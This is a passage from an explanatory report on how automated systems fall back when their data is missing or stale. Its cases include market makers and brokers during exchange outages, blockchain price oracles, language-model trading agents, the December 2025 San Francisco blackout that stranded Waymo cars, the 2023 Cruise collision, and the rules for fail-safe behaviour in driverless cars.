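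A broker in CMC's position can estimate a missing price from a related market that is still open. If price changes in the two markets have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the best simple estimate is √(1 − ρ²) times the error from keeping the last price. The estimate cuts the error by about 69% when the correlation is 0.95, but by only 29% when it is 0.7. Some dealers who needed to offset their risk in S&P 500 options used European share-index futures as a substitute, though Chepkova notes that these were not a clean match.

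By continuing to quote, CMC preserved a service but also created a shared point of failure, because any error in its estimates reaches all the brokers that use them. The brokers that stopped quoting avoided that risk but exposed their customers to a different one, since those customers couldn't close their positions. *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems* reports that at least one currency market maker, a specialist firm that trades with brokers and banks, withdrew its prices entirely because it had no futures data. *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients* (Clancy, 2025) reports that clearing firms, which guarantee and settle their clients' trades, turned some clients away.

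The gap between buying and selling prices for gold briefly grew more than twentyfold. Under the square-root rule, a gap twenty times as wide as normal is right for a price 400 times as old as normal, or a little under seven minutes old if dealers usually work with prices a second old. Dealers also widened the gap because they couldn't use futures to offset what they bought and sold, so the age of the data explains only part of the change.

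Some market makers held back after CME reopened until they were sure the problem was fixed. Reuters' *Global futures reopen after exchange operator CME suffers multi-hour disruption* (2025) attributes the limited damage partly to thin trading on the day after a US holiday. The outage is therefore weak evidence about what would happen on a busy day.

WatersTechnology's *CME’s Duffy addresses outages as exchanges push toward 24/7 trading* (2026) lists further major outages on 27 January and 25 February 2026. CME's clearing house recorded seven outages in 2025, totalling 16 hours and 50 minutes. That is about 0.2% of the year, compared with roughly 0.008% for North American grid control-room software, although the two industries may count outages differently.

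### Protecting a firm and protecting the market

A trading firm has good reasons to withdraw when its price data is bad. It would mostly trade when its quotes were wrong, and a market maker that loses its capital can't keep quoting. In May 2010, a firm that stayed to steady the market could also lose money by buying at very low prices, because the exchanges cancelled trades that were more than 60% away from the earlier price. Suppose a firm bought a $40 share at $15 during the crash and sold it at $38 a few minutes later. The purchase would be cancelled but the sale would stand, so the firm would owe a share and have to buy it back at about $40, losing about $2.

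The criticism is that each firm counts only its own losses when it decides whether to pause. According to the joint SEC and CFTC report, one firm's withdrawal may hardly matter, but many withdrawals at once can cause a collapse. Under the earlier rule, an agent should fall back when the chance of bad data exceeds N / (N + B), where N is the cost of a needless pause and B is the cost of acting on bad data. If N is 1 and B is 49 for a firm, it should pause when that chance exceeds 2%. If its absence also costs other people 50, then counting everyone's losses raises N to 51 and the threshold to 51%.

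When a firm stops quoting, the harm to others depends on how many other firms are still quoting. It is close to zero if twenty remain and very large if none do. For the good of the market, a firm should therefore become more reluctant to leave as others go. But its incentive is the opposite, because a market with few quotes is riskier to trade in and its prices are harder to check.

A firm can soften this conflict by withdrawing in stages. A bid 10% below the last reliable price exposes the firm to little risk unless the price has collapsed, and a few such bids in 2010 would have kept shares from selling for a cent. Exchanges can also pause trading for everyone, as CME did for five seconds. A pause works well when people can resolve the doubt quickly. A longer halt keeps people from closing their positions or offsetting their risk, and it also stops firms that have good data.

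After the 2010 crash, CME Group doubted that the share market could have handled the extra trading if futures had been unavailable. The 2025 outage created a similar situation on a quiet day. Trading in US government bonds thinned and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but the market kept working.

Poor coordination causes much of the harm from a trading halt, and exchanges can reduce that harm by preparing. A month before the CME outage, three European industry associations urged stock exchanges to improve their outage procedures, according to The TRADE's *CME Group markets remain halted* (2025).

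### Price feeds with an age limit

Lending on blockchains shows what happens when nobody is there to make the decision. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and it can run programs that hold and lend digital tokens. A borrower deposits one token as collateral and borrows another. If the collateral loses too much value, the program lets other people repay part of the loan and take collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. The program can't look up market prices itself, so it relies on an outside feed called an oracle.

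A feed typically publishes a new price when the market has moved by a set amount, say 0.5%, or when a set time (the heartbeat interval) has passed, say an hour. The lending program can reject a price whose timestamp is too old, but its age limit has to be longer than the heartbeat interval, or it will reject good prices in a calm market. With an hourly heartbeat and a limit of 70 minutes, the program could go on using a price for over an hour after the feed had failed.

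In May 2022 the token LUNA lost nearly all its value within days. The price feed from Chainlink, a large supplier of price data, had a minimum of 10 cents, and it stopped at about 10.7 cents while the market price fell to around one cent. Venus, a lending program, kept using the feed's price. Two accounts deposited some 230 million LUNA, worth about $24.6 million at that price and $2.3 million in the market. They borrowed about $13.5 million, roughly 55% of the apparent value, and had no reason to repay. Venus was left about $11.2 million short, the difference between the loans and the collateral's market value.

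The feed's minimum price was a range limit, and it rejected a correct price during a real crash. A limit on the price's age would have stopped the loans eventually. A program can react sooner by refusing any price close to the feed's minimum, because the feed cannot report a price below it.

Rejecting a price also has drawbacks, because a program that stops everything can't liquidate borrowers while their collateral loses value. A sensible fallback treats each action separately. Deposits and repayments can continue without a price, while new loans and withdrawals of collateral should stop. Liquidation is harder to decide, because liquidating on an old price can seize a sound borrower's collateral, and waiting can leave lenders with bad debts.

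Two events in late 2025 show how hard it is to choose between following a market price and holding a price steady. On 10 October the dollar-linked token USDe fell to about 65 cents on the exchange Binance, while it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance used its own market price to value customers' collateral, liquidated many customers, and later paid compensation. The lending program Aave valued USDe at the price of another dollar-linked token, so its borrowers didn't lose their collateral because of the dip. In early November the issuer of a token called xUSD disclosed a loss of about $93 million, and the token lost more than half its value. Some lending markets kept valuing it at a fixed price of over a dollar, so they didn't liquidate the loans in time and lenders lost money. Holding a price steady was right in October, when the fall was local and temporary, but wrong in November,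 when the fall was real. Comparing prices from several independent markets could have distinguished the two cases, but checking the age of the price could not.

### Trading agents built on language models

Experiments that vary the age of the prices given to language-model trading agents seem to be rare, so most of the evidence is indirect. In October 2025 the AI company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts. Its early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest and stated that order, but several models read the list backwards and took the oldest price for the current one. Reversing the list fixed the problem. If a list holds ten prices three minutes apart, a model that makes this mistake acts on a price 27 minutes old. For a cryptocurrency with an annual volatility of 60%, that price is typically off by about 0.4%, which amounts to 4% of the stake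 for an agent trading with ten times its own money.

*TradeTrap*, a 2025 study, disturbed one part of a trading agent at a time, such as its market data or its record of its holdings, in simulations with past US share prices. Small disturbances could lead to heavily concentrated positions and large losses. Such simulations can still overstate agents' performance if they carry out each order at the price the agent read, because the real price may move while the agent is thinking.

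That assumption can be expensive for a slow agent, such as the model that took 15 minutes over one question in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's test. The price of a share with 20% volatility typically changes by 0.25% in 15 minutes, or 25 cents on a $100 share. An agent this slow can't safely maintain quotes one cent either side of the price, but the delay matters little to an investor who plans to hold the share for months.

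The surrounding software can check the current price just before it sends an order, just as the condition guard rechecks a database. If it blocks orders when the price has moved by more than 0.1% since the agent read it, a 15-minute delay would cause it to block over two-thirds of them. A tolerance of 0.5% would block about 4%, but the agent would sometimes trade at a price up to 0.5% worse than the one it read. A quicker agent reduces both problems. At 30 seconds, the typical price change is 0.045%, and the 0.1% tolerance would block fewer than 3% of orders.

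## What failures of driverless cars show

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and a large fleet of driverless taxis turned to the same group of people for help. The cars' sensors were working, but the people's answers arrived late. The failure resembled those in financial markets, where much of the harm came from many firms pausing on the same signal. Sensor data played a larger part in two other cases, a 2023 collision in which a car misread an impact and a series of Tesla crashes in poor visibility. All these cars use learned software to interpret their surroundings, whereas most of the grid and market failures involved conventional automation.

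### The San Francisco power cut

The cars belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, which provides tens of thousands of paid trips a day in California. Most of the facts come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses such services. In the first, filed in January, Waymo (2026) answered a judge's questions. The second is the city's February reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the police, fire and emergency departments.

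Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote assistance to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from the week of the outage, the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

| Time | Event |
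|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cope without notable trouble for about five hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
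| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and hurries to park its cars or bring them back |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of trouble with driverless cars |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and together they had 1,593 "stoppage events". The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes from which the car can't proceed without outside help, and its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* expanded the reporting of these events. In over 96% of cases the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. It also describes more than 1,500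 stalled cars, but that figure must refer to stops, which averaged about two per car.

Waymo objects that the 1,593 stops are a poor measure of its effect on traffic because some came from other people's erratic driving, congestion or waiting behind a stationary vehicle, rather than from dark signals. The company also argues that nobody can be sure whether a car needed help without reviewing each stop. That is a fair objection to blaming the confirmation checks for every stop, but a car stuck in congestion still blocks the street, and stopped Waymo cars caused some of the congestion.

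The more favourable figures also leave out how long the cars stopped. A car that waited fifteen minutes at a dark signal and then crossed it would count in the 96%, and could also count among the 7,000 successful crossings. Waymo treats the detailed records as confidential, and the city has asked the CPUC to make them public.

The city's figures come from emergency records not designed for this purpose. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one driverless car. In seven, a stopped Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. First responders moved at least four cars themselves, although Waymo knew of only two.

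These counts could be too high or too low. People may have reported more incidents because the streets were already in chaos, while the city believes that its busy staff recorded far fewer than occurred. The emergency services were also under strain for other reasons. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with a daily average of 507, and most emergency calls that day had nothing to do with driverless cars. The evidence is firmer for the three cases in which a car obstructed firefighters or an ambulance, because the dispatch records give times and places.

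### How the queue grew

Answers slowed because requests arrived faster than people could handle them. Waymo has not published the number of requests, and at a city hearing in March 2026 it declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 50 assistants each need a minute per request, so they can answer 50 a minute. Normally 30 requests arrive each minute, and cars get answers almost immediately. In the blackout 80 arrive each minute, and the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes it holds 600 requests, so a new request waits 12 minutes before an assistant starts on it, even though answering it still takes only a minute.

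The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests drop to 40 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes an hour to clear. This may partly explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended rides. Empty cars also still had to reach a depot or parking place, and some would have met more dark signals on the way.

The size of the fleet limits the queue, because a waiting car doesn't send another request. If 829 moving cars send 80 requests a minute, each car sends one about every ten minutes. Once around 310 cars are waiting, the others send only 50 requests a minute and the queue stops growing. The wait then settles at about six minutes, but more than a third of the fleet is stopped at any moment.

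Stationary cars do disproportionate harm when there are many of them. On a two-lane street with a driverless car at the front of each lane, if each car has a 2% chance of being stuck, independently of the other, both lanes are blocked 0.04% of the time. If the chance is 37%, as in the example, both are blocked about 14% of the time.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars. Assistants who work through requests in order of arrival may spend time on cars that can't move yet. Smith suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when they exceed capacity, and that this can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

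The design had another weakness. As Waymo describes it, a car that sent a request waited for an answer with no time limit. More staff would have made long waits less common, but the car still needed a fallback for an unanswered request, which is itself a missing input. For example, it could have pulled over after a minute without a reply.

The same surge also slowed the hotline that police and firefighters use when a Waymo car is in their way. Dispatchers made 31 calls to it between about 3 and 8 p.m., lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total. They spent most of that time on hold, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes. This was a common-cause failure, because one event blocked streets with cars and delayed the people who could have cleared them. The hotline had also failed during a smaller emergency in June 2025, when five calls brought no effective response until the mayor texted the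 company.

### Waymo's remedies

Waymo now has an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead traffic signals rise suddenly. In the invented example, if the alert went off after five minutes, the backlog would be 150 requests and the wait three minutes. If staff could then cut new requests to 40 a minute, the backlog would clear in 15 minutes, compared with an hour if they acted after 20 minutes. In the actual incident, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of rides.

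The company can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose a car misreads a lit signal as dark once in 1,000 times, perhaps because of glare, and always recognizes a dark one. The chance that it is wrong when it reports a dark signal depends on how many signals really are dark:

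| Share of signals that are dark | Chance that a "dark" reading is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (ordinary day) | 50% |
| 1% (outage just starting) | 9% |
| 90% (inside the blackout) | 0.01% |

It is well worth the delay for a driverless car to ask a human assistant a question on an ordinary day, but during a blackout the assistant almost always confirms what the car has already detected, so the questions take up assistants' time and add very little safety.

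The mark is also an input that can go stale. If it stays in place after the power returns, a "dark" reading is again wrong half the time, but the car no longer asks. The mark should therefore expire unless someone renews it, and cover only the streets that have lost power.

Both remedies concern dark traffic signals, but another emergency would bring different problems. The city is particularly worried about an earthquake, which could start fires, break gas lines and close evacuation routes. Smith notes that if the power cut had also disabled wireless communications, the cars would have had no remote assistance. A time limit on waiting would still help in that case, but a shorter queue wouldn't.

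### What the state has done since

Waymo told the CPUC that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's current rulemaking should address. The city asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority, including emergency plans that companies and public agencies would test together.

The draft of CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), dated 4 September, covers exemptions from taxi rules, the return of suspended permits, the disclosure of operating areas, airport service and vehicles built without driver's controls. It has no section on stopped cars or emergency planning, but it leaves the proceeding open. Hale (2026) reports in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* that the commission has since voted 5–0 to allow airport service.

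The outage came up when Waymo asked to expand its service. San Diego's transit agency objected that stopped cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, and cited San Francisco as an example. In May 2026 the commission's staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, operating measures and messages to riders. The staff found that this answered their question and approved the expansion on 14 August, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). They ruled that San Diego's objection was outside the scope of their review, partly because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is responsible for the safety of driverless cars on the road.

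This division of work makes it harder to deal with a failure like the one in December, because the commission looks mainly at passengers and the people who suffered most from the stopped cars were outside them.

### The Cruise collision

In San Francisco in 2025, driverless cars stayed stopped when they should have moved. A car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, made the opposite error in the same city two years earlier. The CPUC had authorized Cruise on 10 August 2023, the same day as Waymo.

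On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. A car should normally move out of traffic after a minor side impact, so the Cruise car began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching more than 7 miles an hour, and she suffered serious injuries.

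Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the car stopped the second time because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software treated the abnormal difference in wheel speeds as a fault in the car. A side camera had her legs in view the whole time, but the software did not identify them as a person's. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

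The car pulled over as its designers intended, but a wrong input triggered the manoeuvre. Most of the fallbacks described so far begin because an input is missing or doubtful. Here the car had a definite and plausible description of the collision, and nothing in that description indicated that pulling over was unsafe.

Missing data made the error worse. Software that no longer tracks a pedestrian can treat the road as clear, much like the test system that deleted obstacles it hadn't detected for a second. But a person who disappears from a car's tracking during a collision is more likely to be under the car than gone. A better rule would be for the car to stay still until it has located everyone it was tracking just before the impact.

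The relative harms support such a rule. Suppose that moving with a person trapped underneath is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until someone has checked under the car. Under the earlier formula for choosing a fallback, the car should stay still whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds 0.01%. The chance is far higher than that after any collision near a pedestrian.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software so that they would stay still after certain collisions. The DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

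### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, not a driverless one. A person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and take over if the system fails. The system therefore has to detect when its cameras are impaired and warn the driver early enough to respond.

The US regulator NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million vehicles in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. In one of them, in Arizona in November 2023, a Tesla travelling towards a low sun hit and killed a woman who had stopped to help after an earlier collision. NHTSA later expanded its list to the nine crashes described earlier.

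Waymo's cars recognized an unusual situation and asked for help too often, whereas Tesla's software warned the driver too late or not at all. A late warning lets the car travel farther before the driver responds. Suppose a car travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the software needs 2 seconds to detect that glare has impaired its cameras and half a second to warn the driver, and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. The car covers 100 metres before the driver brakes. If the software detected the glare in half a second, the car would cover about 62 metres.

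The driver is also only a partly independent backup, because low sun and thick dust impair people's sight as well as cameras. The driver may therefore be least able to see the road when the warning comes. Tesla's forward cameras sit together behind the windscreen and face the same sun, which limits how useful it is to compare their images. Glare doesn't affect radar, so having radar helps if the software gives it enough weight.

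The software could respond to glare without waiting for the driver. If it slowed from 25 to 15 metres per second as soon as image contrast fell, the car would cover 60 metres in the same 4 seconds. It would also brake more often for harmless glare, which is the usual drawback of an early fallback.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that precedes a decision on whether to seek a recall. By July, the agency had neither sought a recall nor closed the case.

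### Stopping, pulling over or carrying on

A car needs less information to stop where it is than to do anything else, because it doesn't have to know whether the next lane is free or the kerb is clear. In December 2025, Waymo gave a related reason for its design, which was to avoid entering a junction when it wasn't appropriate. The braking calculation supports stopping in place too, since a car that has lost its view ahead often can't count on enough clear road to reach the hard shoulder. The Cruise recall also favoured staying still, at least after certain collisions.

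San Francisco officials object to how stopped driverless cars affect other people. In an earlier legal filing, SFMTA complained of "unplanned stops in unsafe locations" and reported that driverless cars had impeded first responders more than 50 times by August 2023. After the blackout, the city argued that companies must be able to move their cars out of the way of emergency vehicles quickly. Waymo and the city now agree that first responders shouldn't have to move the cars themselves.

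Smith takes a stricter position on pausing in traffic. Under the car industry's classification, a level 4 system handles its own fallback, while a level 3 system relies on a person to take over. A car that keeps driving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help would fit level 4. Smith argues that level 3 may be the better label if the car instead pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver wouldn't. He has pushed for years for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

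Pulling over meets many of these objections, and Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park. But it requires free kerb space, which may not exist in gridlock, and better information than stopping does. If a car's model of its surroundings is wrong, pulling over can do more harm than staying put, as the Cruise collision showed.

Waymo now prefers its cars to keep driving in blackouts, and its updates are meant to let them cross dark junctions more decisively. The 7,000 crossings suggest that they can often do so, but Waymo hasn't said how many a person confirmed first, so they are weaker evidence of what the cars would do unaided.

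Continuing to drive has also caused trouble elsewhere. On 17 November 2026, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported a DMV order that followed what Waymo called recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company then paused freeway driving throughout the US. It had allowed such driving in five of its 13 operating areas. Roadworks can make a stored map wrong overnight, and on a freeway it is risky either to guess or to stop.

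Identifying which input is in doubt resolves much of the disagreement. When a traffic light is out but the car can see the junction, the only uncertainty is whose turn it is, so crossing slowly is reasonable. If the car can't see the junction, it should stop. If it has just hit something, it should stay still until it has accounted for everyone nearby.

The car's decision should also depend on the expected wait for remote assistance. Suppose that crossing on a misread signal is, on average, as bad as blocking a lane for 100 minutes. When an outage is just starting, a "dark" reading has a 9% chance of being wrong, so crossing without confirmation is on average as bad as blocking the lane for 9 minutes. If an assistant will answer in 30 seconds, the car should wait. If the queue is 12 minutes long, it should cross, or pull over if there is space. The car can make this choice well only if the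 remote assistance system reports the expected wait as soon as the car requests help.

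## How fail-safe behaviour is written into rules and specifications

When San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo's cars had a rule for dark traffic lights, but it put no limit on how long a car should wait for an answer. A complete specification of fail-safe behaviour has five parts:

- the trigger that starts the fallback
- the time allowed for the fallback to take effect
- the target state
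- the people or systems that the agent must tell
- the conditions for returning to normal

The rules for grids and markets mostly concern conventional automation, while those for driverless cars also apply to learned software.

### A specification in words and in logic

A simple specification for a car might be: whenever data is older than 0.5 seconds, the fallback is active within 2 seconds. Engineers can also write this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, so that software can check a recording of the car's behaviour against it:

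G (age > 0.5 → F[0,2] fallback)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if this, then that", and F[0,2] means "at some point in the next 2 seconds".

If readings stop, the fallback may start as late as 2 seconds after the data's age passes 0.5 seconds, when the data is 2.5 seconds old. The car in the earlier braking example, which travels at 20 metres per second and last saw 70 metres of clear road, has to start braking within 1.5 seconds, so it could meet this specification and still fail to stop in time. At 60 km/h it would stop with less than a metre to spare. A designer should therefore choose the trigger age and the time allowed so that their sum fits within the switching deadline.

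The formula also has a loophole, because a car satisfies it by starting the fallback and cancelling it a moment later. A stricter version adds a condition for returning to normal:

G (age > 0.5 → F[0,2] (fallback W H[0,3] (age < 0.3)))

H[0,3] means "throughout the last 3 seconds", and W means "until, if ever". The fallback starts within 2 seconds and stays on until the data has been less than 0.3 seconds old for 3 seconds in a row. The age limit for leaving the fallback is lower than the limit for entering it, which keeps the car from switching back and forth.

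Suppose the designer then adds a target state, requiring the car to be stationary within 6 seconds of starting the fallback. If the car's data recovers after 3 seconds, the return condition permits it to resume driving, but the new requirement obliges it to finish stopping. Stopping may be sensible on an empty road but dangerous in fast traffic. A designer could easily overlook this conflict if the requirements were written in ordinary prose.

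Everything depends on what "age" means. If a program along the way replaces each timestamp with its own, a frozen image always looks fresh, the trigger never occurs, and a recording of the crash would pass the check. Zheng and colleagues use a formula that avoids this by referring to the car's real condition. For every possible condition, or mode, it requires:

G (mode = m → state is in the safe set for m)

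For example, when the front camera fails, the safe set might shrink to the speeds at which the car can stop within the distance its other sensors cover. A car that keeps driving too fast with a frozen camera violates the safe-set formula even if it hasn't detected the fault. Zheng and colleagues require the formula to hold with at least a chosen probability, since no car can guarantee it in all circumstances. The two kinds of formula work best together, because the safe-set formula defines the goal and the age formula is a rule the car can follow.

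A trigger can also depend on the agent's uncertainty instead of the age of its data. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, 2025) describes a racing car that stops when the variance of its estimated position exceeds 0.03 square metres, a typical error of about 17 centimetres. This trigger adapts to the car's speed, since the error grows faster at high speed. However, it relies on the car's own estimate of its error, which stays too small when a reading freezes. The car's safety program also requires it to stay stopped until every other program has started and sent data, so missing data counts as a fault from the beginning.

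### A racing car's mode table

*Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (Shan, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually explicit set of triggers for fail-safe behaviour. It describes a full-size racing car that reached about 256 km/h on a circuit in Abu Dhabi. The car's driving software includes learned models, but a separate monitor with fixed rules checks the sensors that measure the car's position and speed.

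The car finds its position by satellite and by matching lidar scans to a map. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation, and the car measures its speed both from its wheels and with a dedicated velocity sensor. The monitor puts the car into one of three modes:

| Condition | Mode |
|---|---|
| Inertial sensor lost | Emergency stop |
| Satellite and lidar positions both lost | Emergency stop |
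| Wheel speed lost | Emergency stop |
| Velocity sensor lost, everything else working | Degraded |
| Only one of the two position sources lost | Normal |
| Velocity sensor disagrees strongly with wheel speed or with the estimated speed | Emergency stop |
| Both position sources far from their predicted values | Emergency stop |
| Any reading moderately far from its predicted value | Degraded |

In degraded mode, the car drives more slowly and plans more cautiously. In an emergency stop, it brakes immediately and keeps its current heading as far as possible. If several checks give different modes, the most cautious one applies. A disagreement between readings counts only if it appears in a large enough share of recent samples.

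The car reacts more strongly to a wrong velocity reading than to a missing one. This makes sense because the car can leave out a sensor once it detects that the sensor has failed. When a reading disagrees with the car's estimate, the cause could be the velocity sensor, slipping wheels or the estimate itself, and the wrong value may already have affected other calculations.

The most questionable entry is the loss of one position source, which leaves the car in normal mode. The remaining source may be accurate, but the car keeps racing with no backup, and a second failure means an emergency stop from full speed. Slowing down after the first failure would make that stop safer. This would probably be the better choice on a public road, but in a race it loses time to guard against a second failure that may never happen.

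The written rules also have a small gap because the conditions for normal mode omit wheel speed. A car that has lost only its wheel-speed signal therefore meets the conditions for both normal mode and an emergency stop. Programmers can resolve this conflict by also applying the rule that the most cautious mode takes priority.

The table covers two of the five parts of a specification, the triggers and the target states. Shan and colleagues leave the thresholds and times to be set for each car. The monitor passes the mode to the planning and control software, but the rules include no step for telling a person and no condition for returning to normal.

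The emergency stop also does not specify where the car ends up. Suppose the car takes a bend with a radius of 100 metres at 50 metres per second, which is within its cornering ability, and then brakes in a straight line at three times the acceleration of gravity. It needs about 43 metres to stop and finishes nearly 9 metres outside its intended path. That may be acceptable on a circuit with run-off areas, but on a road it would put the car in another lane or off the road.

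Ferreira and Fallahi treat the choice of mode as part of a car's design. They assign each fault one of three policies: continue as normal, drive with reduced ability, or only stop.

### Rules for driverless cars

The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE International's J3016 standard, which also defines the levels of driving automation. It means the stable, stopped state that a fallback aims to reach. J3016 defines terms and sets no performance requirements, so it specifies no time limit or stopping place. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, illustrates how much the state can vary. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might stop gently on the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately.

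ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, limits how long a car can take to respond to a fault. It defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car must detect the fault and react within this interval. If it can't reach a safe state that quickly, it needs an emergency mode that keeps it safe until it does.

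The standard gives no figure, so engineers work out the interval for each hazard. In the braking example, the car has 1.5 seconds available at 20 metres per second. A monitor that waits 1 second before declaring a camera lost, plus brakes that take 0.3 seconds to engage, would just fit within that. At 25 metres per second the same stretch of clear road leaves only 0.3 seconds, so the design fails. ISO 26262 also applies only to malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards in which every part works as designed, such as a camera dazzled by low sun, so a company has to check that its fallback works for both kinds of hazard.

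The first worldwide rules for fully automated driving date from 24 June 2026, when a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and approved a companion, Regulation No. 185, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). Regulation No. 185 falls under an older treaty whose members recognize one another's vehicle approvals. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month. But the formal notice for Regulation No. 185, issued on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), allows six months for objections, so that regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It fails if more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

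The United States belongs to the treaty behind the global regulation, but the regulation doesn't bind American carmakers by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country starts its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and can decline if it gives written reasons.

Both texts require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale and a safety case than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell.

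The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the stopped state. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the rules set out when a car must reach this state, but not how or where it should stop. The car might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out before the vote that a manufacturer must report a car that fails to reach the stopped state, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place, because the rules don't define an unsafe place. San Francisco's main complaint about driverless cars is about them stopping in unsafe places.

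The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which are more specific about the fallback. A car should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, though it may brake harder after a severe failure. Once stopped, it may move again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. Gentle braking protects passengers and the cars behind, but the car must start braking sooner. At 4 metres per second squared, the car in the braking example needs 50 metres to stop, so its deadline falls from 1.5 seconds to 1 second.

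### California's new rules

California's DMV finalized its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must describe how its cars reach a minimal risk condition. It must also describe how a driverless car comes to a controlled stop if its system is too badly damaged to reach that condition. California leaves the method and timing to the manufacturer.

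California is much more specific about how companies deal with emergency services. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars electronically, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* dates the emergency provisions from 1 July 2026. During the December outage, one dispatcher stayed on Waymo's hotline for 53 minutes, so the 30-second limit addresses a real failure, though it doesn't ensure that the company can then move the car.

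Companies must also report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. The definition covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive, on the spot or remotely. In the December outage, over 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so only about 60 would probably have counted. The state's utilities commission counts stops more broadly. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's rules leave the commission's separate requirements for robotaxis in place.

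Companies that are still testing must also report hard braking on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or more. An event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. Each report must state what kind of object the car was reacting to, so reports with no object could reveal needless fallbacks, such as braking because a camera has frozen.

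### Rules for grids

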